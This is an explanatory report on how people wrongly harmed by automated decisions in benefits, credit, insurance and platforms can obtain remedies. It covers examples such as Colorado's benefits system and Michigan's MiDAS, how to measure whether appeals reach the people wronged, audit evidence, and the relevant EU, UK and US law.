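# Designing remedies for people harmed by automated decisions at scale

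## Automated decisions, the harm they do and the kinds of remedy

An automated decision is a decision about a person made by software, or by a human who almost always follows the software's output. Public agencies use them to grant and stop benefits, lenders to screen applicants, and online platforms to remove posts and close accounts. The operator is the agency or company that uses the system and is accountable for its decisions. The affected person is the one whose money, rights, record or account the decision changes, and a remedy is anything that puts a wrong decision right.

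The definition covers decisions signed by a person because the signature often adds little. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron described Colorado's public benefits system, in which a caseworker typed in the facts, the software returned a finding on eligibility, and the caseworker issued it. She thought human involvement was a weak safeguard, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it.

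Michigan's unemployment agency created benefit debts with MiDAS, a system it began using in October 2013 that labelled some claims as fraudulent. State law attaches heavy financial penalties to fraud, so the claimants received demands for money. According to Aziz Huq, in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, the software tagged 40,195 claims by 2015 and roughly 85 per cent of the tags were false, or about 34,000 wrong accusations. In an example of a credit refusal from Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, a loan applicant receives only a notice citing "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". Before an account suspension, software checks a user's posts or behaviour against the platform's rules, and the user may learn of the result only when a login fails. Someone who sells goods through that account loses income the same day.

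### Where wrong decisions come from

Some decisions are wrong because the data are wrong. This is a constant risk in data matching, where software compares databases and estimates whether two sets of personal details belong to the same individual. Citron cited press reports that the US "No Fly" matching program mislabelled about 1,500 airline travellers as terrorists every week. The Federal Parent Locator Service, which looks for parents who owe child support, also identified the wrong people, some of whom lost wages before they heard of the supposed debt.

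In other cases the data are right but the rule is wrong or unlawful. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the Colorado system. One of them refused Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Such errors need not be deliberate. Federal law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions, and a programmer might well be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The Colorado software also gave food stamps to students who did not qualify for them, so correcting every error would have meant taking money from some people as well as paying it to others.

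A third source is statistical error that the operator accepted in advance. In an invented example, an agency screens a million claims, of which 1 per cent are fraudulent. Its software catches 90 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest claims. It therefore flags 9,000 fraudulent claims and 19,800 honest ones, so about 69 per cent of the flags are false. These errors result from the rarity of fraud and the threshold the operator chose, not from a malfunction, and the operator could have calculated them beforehand. They may be tolerable if each flag leads to a phone call, but they are hard to justify if each flag leads to a penalty.

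Finally, a sound rule can be applied to a case its makers did not foresee. Citron's example is a medical provider who bills Medicaid for twelve services where state policy generally covers ten. The software pays for ten without checking whether exceptional circumstances would justify the other two. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) raises a similar concern about predictive scores. The same applicant can pass one lender's rule and fail another's because one may favour applicants with families while the other may use the zip code. The article argues that an individual has a right to be the exception.

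These sources of error are difficult to tell apart from the outside. Citron imagines a sixty-year-old Colorado woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless because a temporary stay of under ninety days does not disqualify her, and that status can raise her food stamp benefits. The software classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misrecorded the stay, or a programmer may have written a rule that excludes anyone who has slept at a relative's home. The woman cannot know which happened, although a misrecorded stay would harm only her and a bad rule would harm every claimant in her position.

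### Why scale changes the problem

When a programmer misreads a rule, the mistake wrongs everyone the rule covers from the day the update goes live, whereas a caseworker's misreading wrongs only the people that caseworker deals with. By a newspaper account that Citron cites, the Colorado system made up to 11,000 errors a month. The state's food stamp error rate was 7.42 per cent in 2005, up from about 2.93 per cent before the launch and above the national rate of 5.48 per cent. Most decisions were still correct, which makes a fault of this size hard to detect for a claimant who sees only one letter.

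Some faults are hard to see in a single case. Suppose hiring software marks down everyone over 55. A rejected applicant of 58 sees only their own rejection, which could have happened for many reasons. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) makes the general point that statistics can demonstrate some AI injuries only at the level of the group. The operator may be no better informed. The Colorado system, for example, could not produce a list of the people whose benefits it had ended.

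Scale has one advantage for remedies, because software that treats thousands of people identically leaves a pattern that an investigator can test, and a single repair to the code corrects every later decision at almost no extra cost. But the repair doesn't change past decisions, and individual complaints do not reliably lead to one. Leslie (2024), in *AI and automation*, draws on the experience of British public lawyers and reports that many clients have their problem resolved before the case reaches court, which leaves a potentially unlawful system running for everyone else.

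### What a remedy can do, and who can provide it

For the Michigan claimant wrongly penalized for fraud, a remedy can stop the harm by suspending collection while someone reviews the case. It can reverse the decision and remove the fraud finding. It can restore what the claimant lost by refunding the penalty, paying any benefit withheld and clearing the record wherever other bodies have copied it. It can compensate the claimant for consequences that a refund does not cover, such as an eviction. It can also prevent repetition by changing the data, the rule or the threshold, or by giving up the system.

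A person can get one of these without the others. Stewart describes a credit bureau that acknowledges an error but fails to update the record, leaving the affected person no better off. Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules", but operators often meet only part of this demand. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), Pi, Lichner and colleagues followed 43 disputes over AI systems and sorted the results into individual restitution, change to the system, wider structural or policy reform, and little or no resolution. Success was often partial or reversible. The researchers chose well-documented cases for their variety, so the results show which outcomes are possible but are not a reliable guide to how common they are.

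An affected person usually starts with internal review, the most immediate but least independent option, in which the operator re-examines its own decision. An outside body, such as an ombudsman, can review the case without the expense of a trial. A regulator can investigate a whole system and order changes, but the operator may not comply. Pi and colleagues note that the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which has no establishment or assets in the EU, has not complied with European data protection fines. Courts can bind an unwilling operator, but they are slow, and Leslie observes that people who depend on an authority for welfare or immigration status hesitate to sue it. Class actions spread the cost, and several submissions analysed in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) also call for them because AI tends to affect people as members of a group.

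A reviewer's powers matter as much as who the reviewer is. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) contrasts merits review, which covers whether the decision was right on the facts, law and policy, with judicial review, which covers only whether the process was lawful. A claimant whose file contains a false income figure needs merits review.

The remaining route is for the operator to correct the decisions for everyone affected, without waiting for individual complaints. Operators sometimes do this only under pressure. For example, student protests forced the British authorities to withdraw the algorithm that had graded the A-level school-leaving exams.

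### Contestation, recourse and explanation

Writers on automated decisions use three terms that are easy to confuse. Contestation means challenging a decision as wrong and asking the operator to change it. Recourse means treating the decision as correct and changing one's own circumstances to get a better one next time. An explanation is an account of why the decision came out as it did.

The refused borrower can have an explanation, recourse or contestation without the others. The notice about her credit history and debts is an explanation. If she pays down a credit card and applies again in six months, she is using recourse. If the debts belong to a stranger with the same name, she needs contestation, because advice to reduce her debts would make her compensate for the lender's mistake. Recourse and contestation do overlap somewhat. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024)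 reports a view that telling people which "actionable changes" would flip a prediction offers a limited kind of contestability. This is partly right, since a borrower who learns that she would have qualified with an income above a certain figure, and already earns more, has found an error. But the lender still has to listen to her and correct it.

Stewart describes how a person's attempt to contest a decision can fail at several points. She may not know why the decision went against her. She may have an explanation but no evidence to test it against, or have evidence but nowhere to take it. She may find a forum that has no standards for deciding when a challenge succeeds, or win and see nothing corrected. According to Stewart, most regulation and research deals with the first problem and neglects the others. An operator can therefore fully comply with a requirement to explain its decisions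 without ever reversing one.

### Citron's *Technological Due Process*

Citron set out much of this problem in 2008, before machine learning was common in government. She starts from a distinction in American administrative law. When an agency decides about an individual, due process entitles that person to notice and a hearing. When it makes a rule for the general public, individual hearings are impractical, so the public participates in the rulemaking instead. Software does both at once. In Colorado it decided individual claims while applying hundreds of rules that programmers had altered when translating them into code, and the people subject to those rules had no chance to comment on them.

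The hearing does not make up for this, because a claimant whose notice gives no proper reasons cannot prepare, and the hearing officer is inclined to believe the computer. An expert could examine the code, but courts usually decide whether to require extra procedure using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the claimant's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government. Citron objects that a test confined to one case compares the cost of the expert with the expected benefit to one claimant, when it should count the benefit to everyone under the same faulty rule, since one repair serves them all. If an expert costs $40,000 and a correction is worth $900 to each of 5,000 people (again invented figures), the cost far exceeds the benefit to one claimant but is far below the $4.5 million benefit to the whole group.

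Citron wanted agencies to build in audit trails recording the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, train hearing officers about automation bias, and require those officers to explain in detail any reliance on the software. She also wanted the source code published, and she opposed automating policies that call for human discretion. Her evidence came largely from audits, litigation and press reports about systems in trouble, so it is better evidence of how automation fails than of how often it does. Publishing code helps most where people wrote the rules, because a scoring model trained on past cases may have no faulty line for an expert to find.

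### Should there be a general right to contest?

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should give individuals a right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. European data protection law already contains such a right. American proposals at the time concentrated on governing whole systems, and Kaminski and Urban want to add the individual right to that approach. They base their case on the long tradition of due process theory and extend it to private companies, whose decisions can affect a person as seriously as a government agency's.

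A right to contest automated decisions could follow one of four models, depending on two choices lawmakers make. They can fix the details in advance, including the notice, the deadlines and the manner of complaint, or they can announce the right and leave the details to whoever applies it. Separately, they can guarantee only a process, or they can also set substantive grounds on which a challenge should succeed. A bare right to contest gives an operator a lot of room to design a procedure that changes nothing.

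Challenges to automated decisions cost money and may reduce the savings that led the operator to automate, and opaque models are hard to challenge. Huq argues that individual appeals to a human can also make matters worse. He cites research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which adding human judgement to a simple statistical tool tended to produce more mistakes. With predicted exam grades, for example, he also expects richer and better-informed families to appeal more, while grades that are wrongly high stay in place because nobody appeals an error in their own favour. Huq would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated instrument, enforced through mandatory audits or an ombudsman.

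The argument from human error seems the weaker of the two. Research on prediction has little bearing on an appeal in which the claimant produces a payslip that the software never had. Huq's own figures for Michigan also count against the argument, since people working with MiDAS made false fraud findings about 44 per cent of the time, a dreadful rate but about half that of the software alone. The objection that people use appeals unequally is harder to answer, and a right to contest cannot solve that problem alone. Audits, however, miss facts that no auditor knows, such as the two weeks at the sister's house. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that individual challenges can also uncover systemic errors, which is a good reason to keep both. But an appeal that exposes a bad rule does nothing for past victims who never appealed unless the operator looks for them. The number of successful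 appeals is therefore a poor guide to reach, the share of wrongly treated people whose decisions are actually corrected.

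## Measuring whether a remedy reaches people

An appeal helps a wronged person only if the operator tells her about the decision, she contests it, a reviewer considers her case on the merits, she wins, and the operator carries out the result. Multiplying the rates for these five stages gives the reach of the appeal system, provided that each rate is measured among the wronged people who completed the stage before.

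Suppose an operator makes 1,000,000 decisions and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, which leaves 50,000 people wronged. The rates below are invented.

| Stage | Share who get through | Wronged people left |
|---|---|---|
| Told of the decision | 80% | 40,000 |
| Contests it | 10% | 4,000 |
| Gets a review on the merits | 60% | 2,400 |
| Wins | 70% | 1,680 |
| Sees the result carried out | 90% | 1,512 |

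The remedy reaches 1,512 of 50,000 people, or 3 per cent. Most of the loss comes from people who know about the decision but do not contest it. Even if the operator perfected the other four stages, reach would be only 10 per cent. If reviewers recognised every wronged claimant, reach would rise from 3 to 4.3 per cent, while doubling the share of people who contest would raise it to 6 per cent. The 6 per cent figure holds only if the additional claimants succeed at the later stages as often as the others, which is uncertain because people who need prompting may have less evidence.

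The calculation leaves out corrections that the operator makes without an appeal, though these also count towards reach, and it gives late corrections the same weight as prompt ones. The final stage is easy to overlook, since an operator can record a win for the complainant without correcting anything. Court records are little help in estimating the rates because, as Stewart warns, the mix of failures found in litigation reflects which disputes reach a court, and not necessarily how common each barrier is.

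### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Operators that publish anything about appeals often publish the overturn rate, the share of reviewed appeals in which the reviewer reverses the original decision. This rate covers only decisions that were appealed and reviewed, so it doesn't measure the share of all decisions that are wrong.

In the example, 950,000 people received a correct decision and the operator told 760,000 of them. If 1 per cent of those people appeal, that adds 7,600 appeals, of which 4,560 get a review at the same 60 per cent rate, and none succeeds. Reviewers then decide 6,960 cases in total and reverse 1,680, an overturn rate of about 24 per cent, although only 5 per cent of the decisions were wrong.

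The difference is selection bias: wronged people are ten times as likely to appeal as the rest. If both groups are equally likely to hear of the decision and to get a review, and only wronged people win, then

overturn rate = (e × a × w) / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

where e is the error rate, a is the share of wronged people who appeal, b is the share of correctly treated people who appeal, and w is the share of wronged appellants who win. If b falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the overturn rate rises to 59 per cent. If b rises to 10 per cent, it falls to 3.5 per cent. The error rate is 5 per cent throughout, so nobody can work it out from the overturn rate without knowing who appeals.

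Dividing the 1,680 reversals by all 1,000,000 decisions makes the opposite mistake, which favours the operator. It gives an apparent error rate of 0.17 per cent, about a thirtieth of the true one, because it assumes that everyone who did not come forward was treated correctly. Counts of platform appeals, credit complaints and registrations for settlement money have the same defect if nobody knows how many people had grounds to come forward.

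### Auditing decisions that nobody contested

An auditor can estimate the missing figure, the error rate among uncontested decisions, by drawing a random sample of them and deciding each one afresh. In the example, 46,000 of the 988,400 uncontested decisions are wrong. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 47 wrong ones, which scales up to an estimate of roughly 46,000, with a 95 per cent margin of about 13,000 either way. Adding the 4,000 wronged people who did contest brings the total to about 50,000 and puts reach at 3 per cent, with a range from about 2.4 to 4.1 per cent. A thousand case files are therefore enough to show that the appeal system misses nearly everyone who was wronged, including people who could not have complained because they never heard of the decision.

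*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), reports an audit much like this. Medicare Advantage is the privately run form of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, and prior authorization is the insurer's approval before treatment. The inspectors randomly sampled 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, and 247 were usable. Coding experts compared the files with Medicare's coverage rules. When a case depended on medical need, the inspectors counted the service as necessary only if a panel of three physicians agreed.

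They estimated that 13.3 per cent of the denied requests had met Medicare's rules (95 per cent confidence interval 8.9 to 19.3), or about 1,631 in one week. In an earlier report, covering 2014 to 2016, the same office found that insurers reversed about 75 per cent of the denials that patients and providers appealed. That reversal rate was probably several times the error rate among all denials, although the two figures cover different periods and the older one includes refusals to pay for treatment already given.

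The inspectors also recorded what happened after the denials, so their audit measures how often the remedy reached people. Within three months the insurers had reversed an estimated 343 of the 1,631 wrong denials, or 21 per cent, mostly after appeals. In the sample, the insurers reversed every wrong denial that someone appealed, so the main problem was that most wrong denials were not appealed. The 21 per cent is rough because it rests on few cases and leaves out later reversals. Insurers might also dispute some of the errors, since official guidance did not settle when they could add their own clinical criteria. A reversal also does not undo the delay. One 81-year-old with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for approval of a scan.

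The inspectors also sampled refusals to pay for completed treatment, and their review of one claim revealed a software fault. An insurer's system had picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, which made the provider appear out of network. The insurer noticed only when the inspectors asked for the file. It paid the $108 claim and reported that the same error might have affected 163 other payment requests.

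A single audit soon goes out of date. The US Department of Labor runs a permanent one for unemployment insurance, which *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) describes. Each year it covers at least 150 denials per state in each of three categories: insufficient past earnings, the reason for leaving the job, and other conditions such as availability for work. The auditors read the file, conduct new interviews and collect new evidence. This partly answers the objection that audits miss facts nobody recorded, though the auditors look only at the ground on which the state refused the claim.

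Over ten years, between 9 and 19 per cent of denials were improper, meaning the worker was entitled to the benefit. For denials based on earnings, the national rate in 2023 was 11.26 per cent, compared with 25.58 per cent in California and 34.81 per cent in Georgia. The state figures are imprecise because they are based on 134 and 146 cases. O'Rourke also warns against ranking states whose eligibility rules differ.

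The audit also helps locate the cause of errors. Incorrect wage records accounted for 98 per cent of the errors in Georgia's earnings denials, which suggests the problem was the data rather than the rule. In California, 97 per cent of such denials contained an error, but most of these errors were procedural and the worker would have been denied anyway. Counting every procedural error as a wrongful denial would have overstated the harm almost fourfold.

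The department publishes a second rate that leaves out improper denials already corrected by the time of the audit, whether on appeal or on the agency's own initiative. Comparing it with the full rate comes close to directly measuring whether a remedy reaches people. The programme is still running, and the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* gives states the procedures and key dates for completing their 2025 samples.

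### How often Americans appeal health insurance denials

US health insurance is useful for comparing appeals with denials because some insurers must report both. The data don't show that software made most of these denials, so they are evidence of how people use an appeal system, but only indirect evidence of how people respond to automated decisions. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI.

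The most complete counts are for 2024 and come from two analyses by the health policy research organisation KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The second covers individual insurance sold through the federal website HealthCare.gov under the Affordable Care Act (ACA).

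| Type of decision | Denied | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 4.1 million of 52.8 million (7.7%) | 11.5% | 80.7%, in full or in part |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | about 85 million of 451 million (19%) | under 1% | about 34% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization, 2022 | 72,029 of 260,986 (27.6%) | 6.4% | 28.7% |

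About 9 per cent of Medicare Advantage denials ended in a successful appeal (the product of the last two columns), compared with roughly one in a thousand on HealthCare.gov. Neither rate measures reach, since many of the denials were presumably correct. The HealthCare.gov figure also covers claims that insurers received after treatment. A quarter of the recorded reasons for denial there were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5 per cent concerned medical necessity. Some providers will have filed a new claim and been paid, so the 85 million denials do not imply that nearly that many people went without care.

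Overturn rates varied widely among insurers, with Centene reversing 95.5 per cent of appealed Medicare Advantage denials and Kaiser 51 per cent. A rate like Centene's could mean that the insurer refuses too readily, that doctors often leave out documents and supply them on appeal, or that the appeal process is more careful. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and the inspector general's office has suggested that this encourages insurers to review the first appeal more carefully. HealthCare.gov customers have to request outside review themselves. They did so at least 5,881 times in 2024, in about 4 per cent of the cases where the insurer had upheld its denial.

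KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer but less informative figures, for 2025, from the largest insurers, which had to post prior authorization results on their websites for the first time by March 2026. These insurers denied 12 per cent of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14 per cent in Medicaid managed care and 18 per cent in ACA plans. They reversed 67, 47 and 43 per cent of appealed denials respectively. The apparent fall in Medicare Advantage reversals from 80.7 to 67 per cent is not evidence of a trend, because KFF weighted the 2025 figures by enrolment and left out urgent requests and smaller insurers.

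The rules for 2025 required insurers to report percentages but not the counts behind them. An insurer reporting that 0 per cent of appeals succeeded may have rejected every appeal or received none, and nobody can calculate from the percentages what share of its denials people appealed.

### Who does not appeal, and why

Surveys show higher rates of appeal than insurers' records do. The Commonwealth Fund (2026), a health research foundation, commissioned phone and online interviews in English and Spanish between July and October 2025. *Survey finds 1 in 5 privately insured adults reported coverage denials* (2026), the American Hospital Association's summary of the results, reports that one in five of nearly 4,600 people with private insurance said an insurer had refused care a doctor recommended for them or a family member in the past year. About half of those affected appealed. People probably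 remember the refusals that mattered and may count a phone call as an appeal, whereas insurers count every claim. In a 2023 KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal.

Many people do not know that they can appeal. Respondents to the Commonwealth Fund survey mentioned being unsure whether they had the right to appeal, whether it would matter, or whom to contact. When KFF asked insured adults whether they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 40 per cent thought they did, 51 per cent were unsure and 9 per cent thought they did not. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta et al., 2024) reported that more than half of insured adults who did not challenge a bill for something they believed their plan should cover were unsure that they could.

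For others the obstacle is the strain of the process. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions studied claimants of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, in its *PIP Claimant Research* (2018). Claimants must ask the department to reconsider a decision before they can appeal to a tribunal. Disability Rights UK reports that, among people who stopped after a reconsideration left their award unchanged, 37 per cent thought an appeal would be too stressful, 20 per cent did not expect the award to change, and 20 per cent were too unwell. Some also could not get help. Those who expected no change may well have been wrong. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, notes that people refused twice see no point in going on, despite high success rates at the tribunal, and often put their energy into applying for other benefits instead.

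Appealing also takes time, and the amount at stake may not justify it. In *My Taxes Are Too Darn High*, Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025) used a field experiment and a quasi-experiment to show that the expected saving and the trouble of filing both significantly affect whether American households protest their property taxes. This is stronger evidence than people's stated reasons, although a homeowner disputing a tax bill has less to fear than someone whose income depends on the agency.

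UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* describes a study of 51,299 denied claims from privately insured adults between 2017 and 2019. Patients with household incomes below $50,000, or their providers, were less likely to contest a denial and less likely to win. The difference in success rates was small, at about 48 per cent for low-income households and 52 per cent for those above $100,000, according to the trade publication OR Manager (2025). A successful challenge saved $136 on average. Michal Horný, who led the study, suspects that poorer people cannot spare hours on the phone, and wants insurers to accept challenges through an online form at any hour. His explanation remains a hypothesis because the data do not show whether the patient or the provider made the challenge.

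Patients from racial and ethnic minorities also contested less often, but won more often when they did. The researchers suggest one explanation, that some of these patients challenged only obvious errors. If so, the higher success rate is another case of selection bias, and an operator comparing groups only by overturn rate would conclude that its process served these patients best.

Clearer letters can help people who do not know their rights, and simpler forms can help those short of time. Neither helps much when claimants are too ill to appeal. These claimants need the operator to find the error without waiting for an appeal.

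### Figures an operator should publish

Detailed figures can lead a regulator to eliminate a troublesome type of decision. In 2025 Massachusetts required some private insurers to submit prior authorization counts for each type of service. According to KFF, the state then banned prior authorization requirements for a wide range of in-network services, including some for which insurers received many requests and approved most. The federal government has proposed requiring insurers to publish counts with standard denominators and the number of requests still denied after appeal, but not a breakdown by service.

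An operator that wants others to be able to check its reach should publish the following each year, as counts and separately for each type of decision:

- decisions made and decisions that went against the person, showing how many software made alone and how many a human approved
- people told of an adverse decision, and notices that failed to arrive
- people who contested, with a breakdown by income, disability and language where the operator lawfully holds that information
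- appeals reviewed on the merits, and appeals rejected for a missed deadline or missing form
- full and partial reversals, with the reason for each: new evidence, wrong data, a wrong rule or a reviewer's different judgement
- reversals actually carried out, and the time from the original decision to the correction, including the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median
- corrections made without an appeal
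- the error rate in a random audit of uncontested decisions, with the sample size, the margin of error and whether the auditors spoke to the people affected
- the resulting estimate of reach

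## Finding out what the law already requires

An operator designing a remedy needs to know what the law already requires, and an affected person needs to know what she can insist on. The answer depends largely on how much a human took part in the decision, so a borderline case is a good test of the laws below. In this case, a woman applies to a bank for a €10,000 loan. Software gives her a low score because her credit file contains a stranger's debts. A bank employee, who almost always follows the score, signs the refusal.

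| Law | Position in December 2026 | Notice and reasons | Contestation and human review | Correction and compensation | Who can act for many people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force | Existence and logic of the automated decision | Yes, if the decision is solely automated | Both | Non-profit bodies and consumer associations |
| UK data protection law | In force | Information about the decision | Yes, if no human was meaningfully involved | Both | Non-profit bodies the person authorises |
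| EU Consumer Credit Directive | National rules due to apply since 20 November | Notice of automation, explanation of the assessment | Yes, even if a human took part | Review of the refusal; compensation under national law | Consumer associations |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force; most high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Both, for high-risk systems | Complaint to a regulator only | Neither | Consumer associations |
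| EU Platform Work Directive | National rules due since 2 December | Written reasons | Yes | Both | Workers' representatives |
| EU Product Liability Directive | National rules due by 9 December | No | No | Compensation for certain losses | Consumer associations |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 text | Start postponed to 30 June 2026; text under dispute | Both | Human review where feasible | Correction of data only | Attorney general |
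| California privacy rules | Main duties start on 1 January 2027 | Both | Opt-out or human appeal | Correction of data only | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| Brazilian data protection law | In force | Criteria, on request | Review, not necessarily by a human | Both | Public bodies and associations |
| Canadian federal directive | In force for federal agencies | Both | Information on existing appeals | Neither | Nobody |

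### The GDPR and the word "solely"

The European right to contest that Kaminski and Urban cite is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22(1) bars an operator from making a decision solely by automated means if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision. When a law authorises the automation, that law must include its own safeguards, so a benefit claimant's right to contest may depend on a national statute.

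*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses these rights alongside Article 15(1)(h), which lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A recital in the regulation's non-binding preamble also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached.

Many automated decisions fall outside Article 22 because, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes, it applies only to those based "solely" on automated processing. The bank will argue that its employee made the decision. The borrower has two replies. A signature from someone with no real influence on the result does not count as human involvement, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be the decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Both replies depend on how often the bank departs from its scores, and only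 the bank has that figure. An operator can avoid the dispute by offering the same review to everyone whose refusal involved a score.

Other parts of the GDPR help her whether or not the decision was solely automated. She can have inaccurate data corrected, and whoever corrects it must normally inform the organisations that received it. She can also claim compensation for financial or other damage caused by an infringement. But correcting the data does not reverse the decision, so the bank could delete the stranger's debts from its records and let the refusal stand.

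In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change to Article 22. It would state when solely automated decisions are allowed, and would let an operator treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions. The difference matters most in unclear cases, because under a prohibition the operator has to justify itself.

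By March 2026, a compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the proposed change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that talks between the institutions could start only once the European Parliament had settled its own position. White covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but does not mention Article 22. The existing wording of Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a replacement.

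### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain has already made a change of this kind through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, the operator must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Other significant decisions no longer have to fall under one of the three exceptions, although the operator still needs a lawful basis for using the data.

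In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant, solely automated decision. The operator must tell the person about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets ministers refine these rules by regulation, including what counts as meaningful involvement. A British borrower therefore keeps her right to contest a refusal but loses much of her power to object to automation itself. The employee's signature raises the same difficulty as in the EU.

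People looking for advice may find guidance that describes the old law. The ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, says that all the Act's data protection provisions are in force, but still lists the three old exceptions as if they applied generally. Its practical advice is more useful. An operator has one month to answer a request, can extend that by two months in some circumstances, and can rarely charge a fee. Someone dissatisfied with the answer should complain to the operator first, then to the regulator, and can also go to court.

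### Rules that still apply when a human signs

For borrowers in the EU, the revised Consumer Credit Directive removes most of the difficulty with "solely". Member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. The new rights apply whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if an employee countersigns the score. The consumer can demand human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment and a chance to give her view. She can also ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal. The lender must tell a rejected applicant that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

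This is the most useful law for the woman in the test case, because it lets her seek a new decision without arguing over the employee's role. It does not entitle her to the loan. It also covers only consumer credit, generally up to €100,000, so it would not help with a mortgage or a business loan. How much the lender must explain is uncertain. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats the GDPR's similar wording as an important guide to the directive, but acknowledges that not everyone agrees.

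Couriers and drivers who find work through apps have more rights under the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons for such a decision by the day it takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks.

The directive also sets out what happens after a successful challenge, which the GDPR and the AI Act largely leave open. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or offer adequate compensation if correction is impossible. The platform must then take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it. The two-week limit is weak because the platform can take two weeks just to reply to a request for review, so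 a worker could still be waiting when the time for correction runs out. People who use a platform without working through it have separate rights under the Digital Services Act.

### When a person can use the AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which earlier sections call operators. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, exam marking and decisions on public benefits. It also lists assessments of people's creditworthiness, as the trade body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

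Under the AI Act's definition, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate an output (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the text). Software that only executes rules written by programmers may fall outside this definition, so the Act might not cover the Colorado benefits system that Citron describes, even though its rules were faulty. The GDPR has no inference requirement.

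Three provisions matter most to an affected person:

- Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.
- Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.
- Article 86 allows a person to demand an explanation from the deployer.

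Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, except systems in critical infrastructure. As with the GDPR, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that these effects harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. If so, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human approved the decision. But it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it, and it does not entitle her to have the decision changed.

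The date from which people can use Article 86 is harder to establish than it should be. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 113, which sets the Act's timetable. The amendment kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 26(11) is in Section 3, so it is also postponed. Articles 85 and 86 are in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so both formally began to apply on 2 August 2026.

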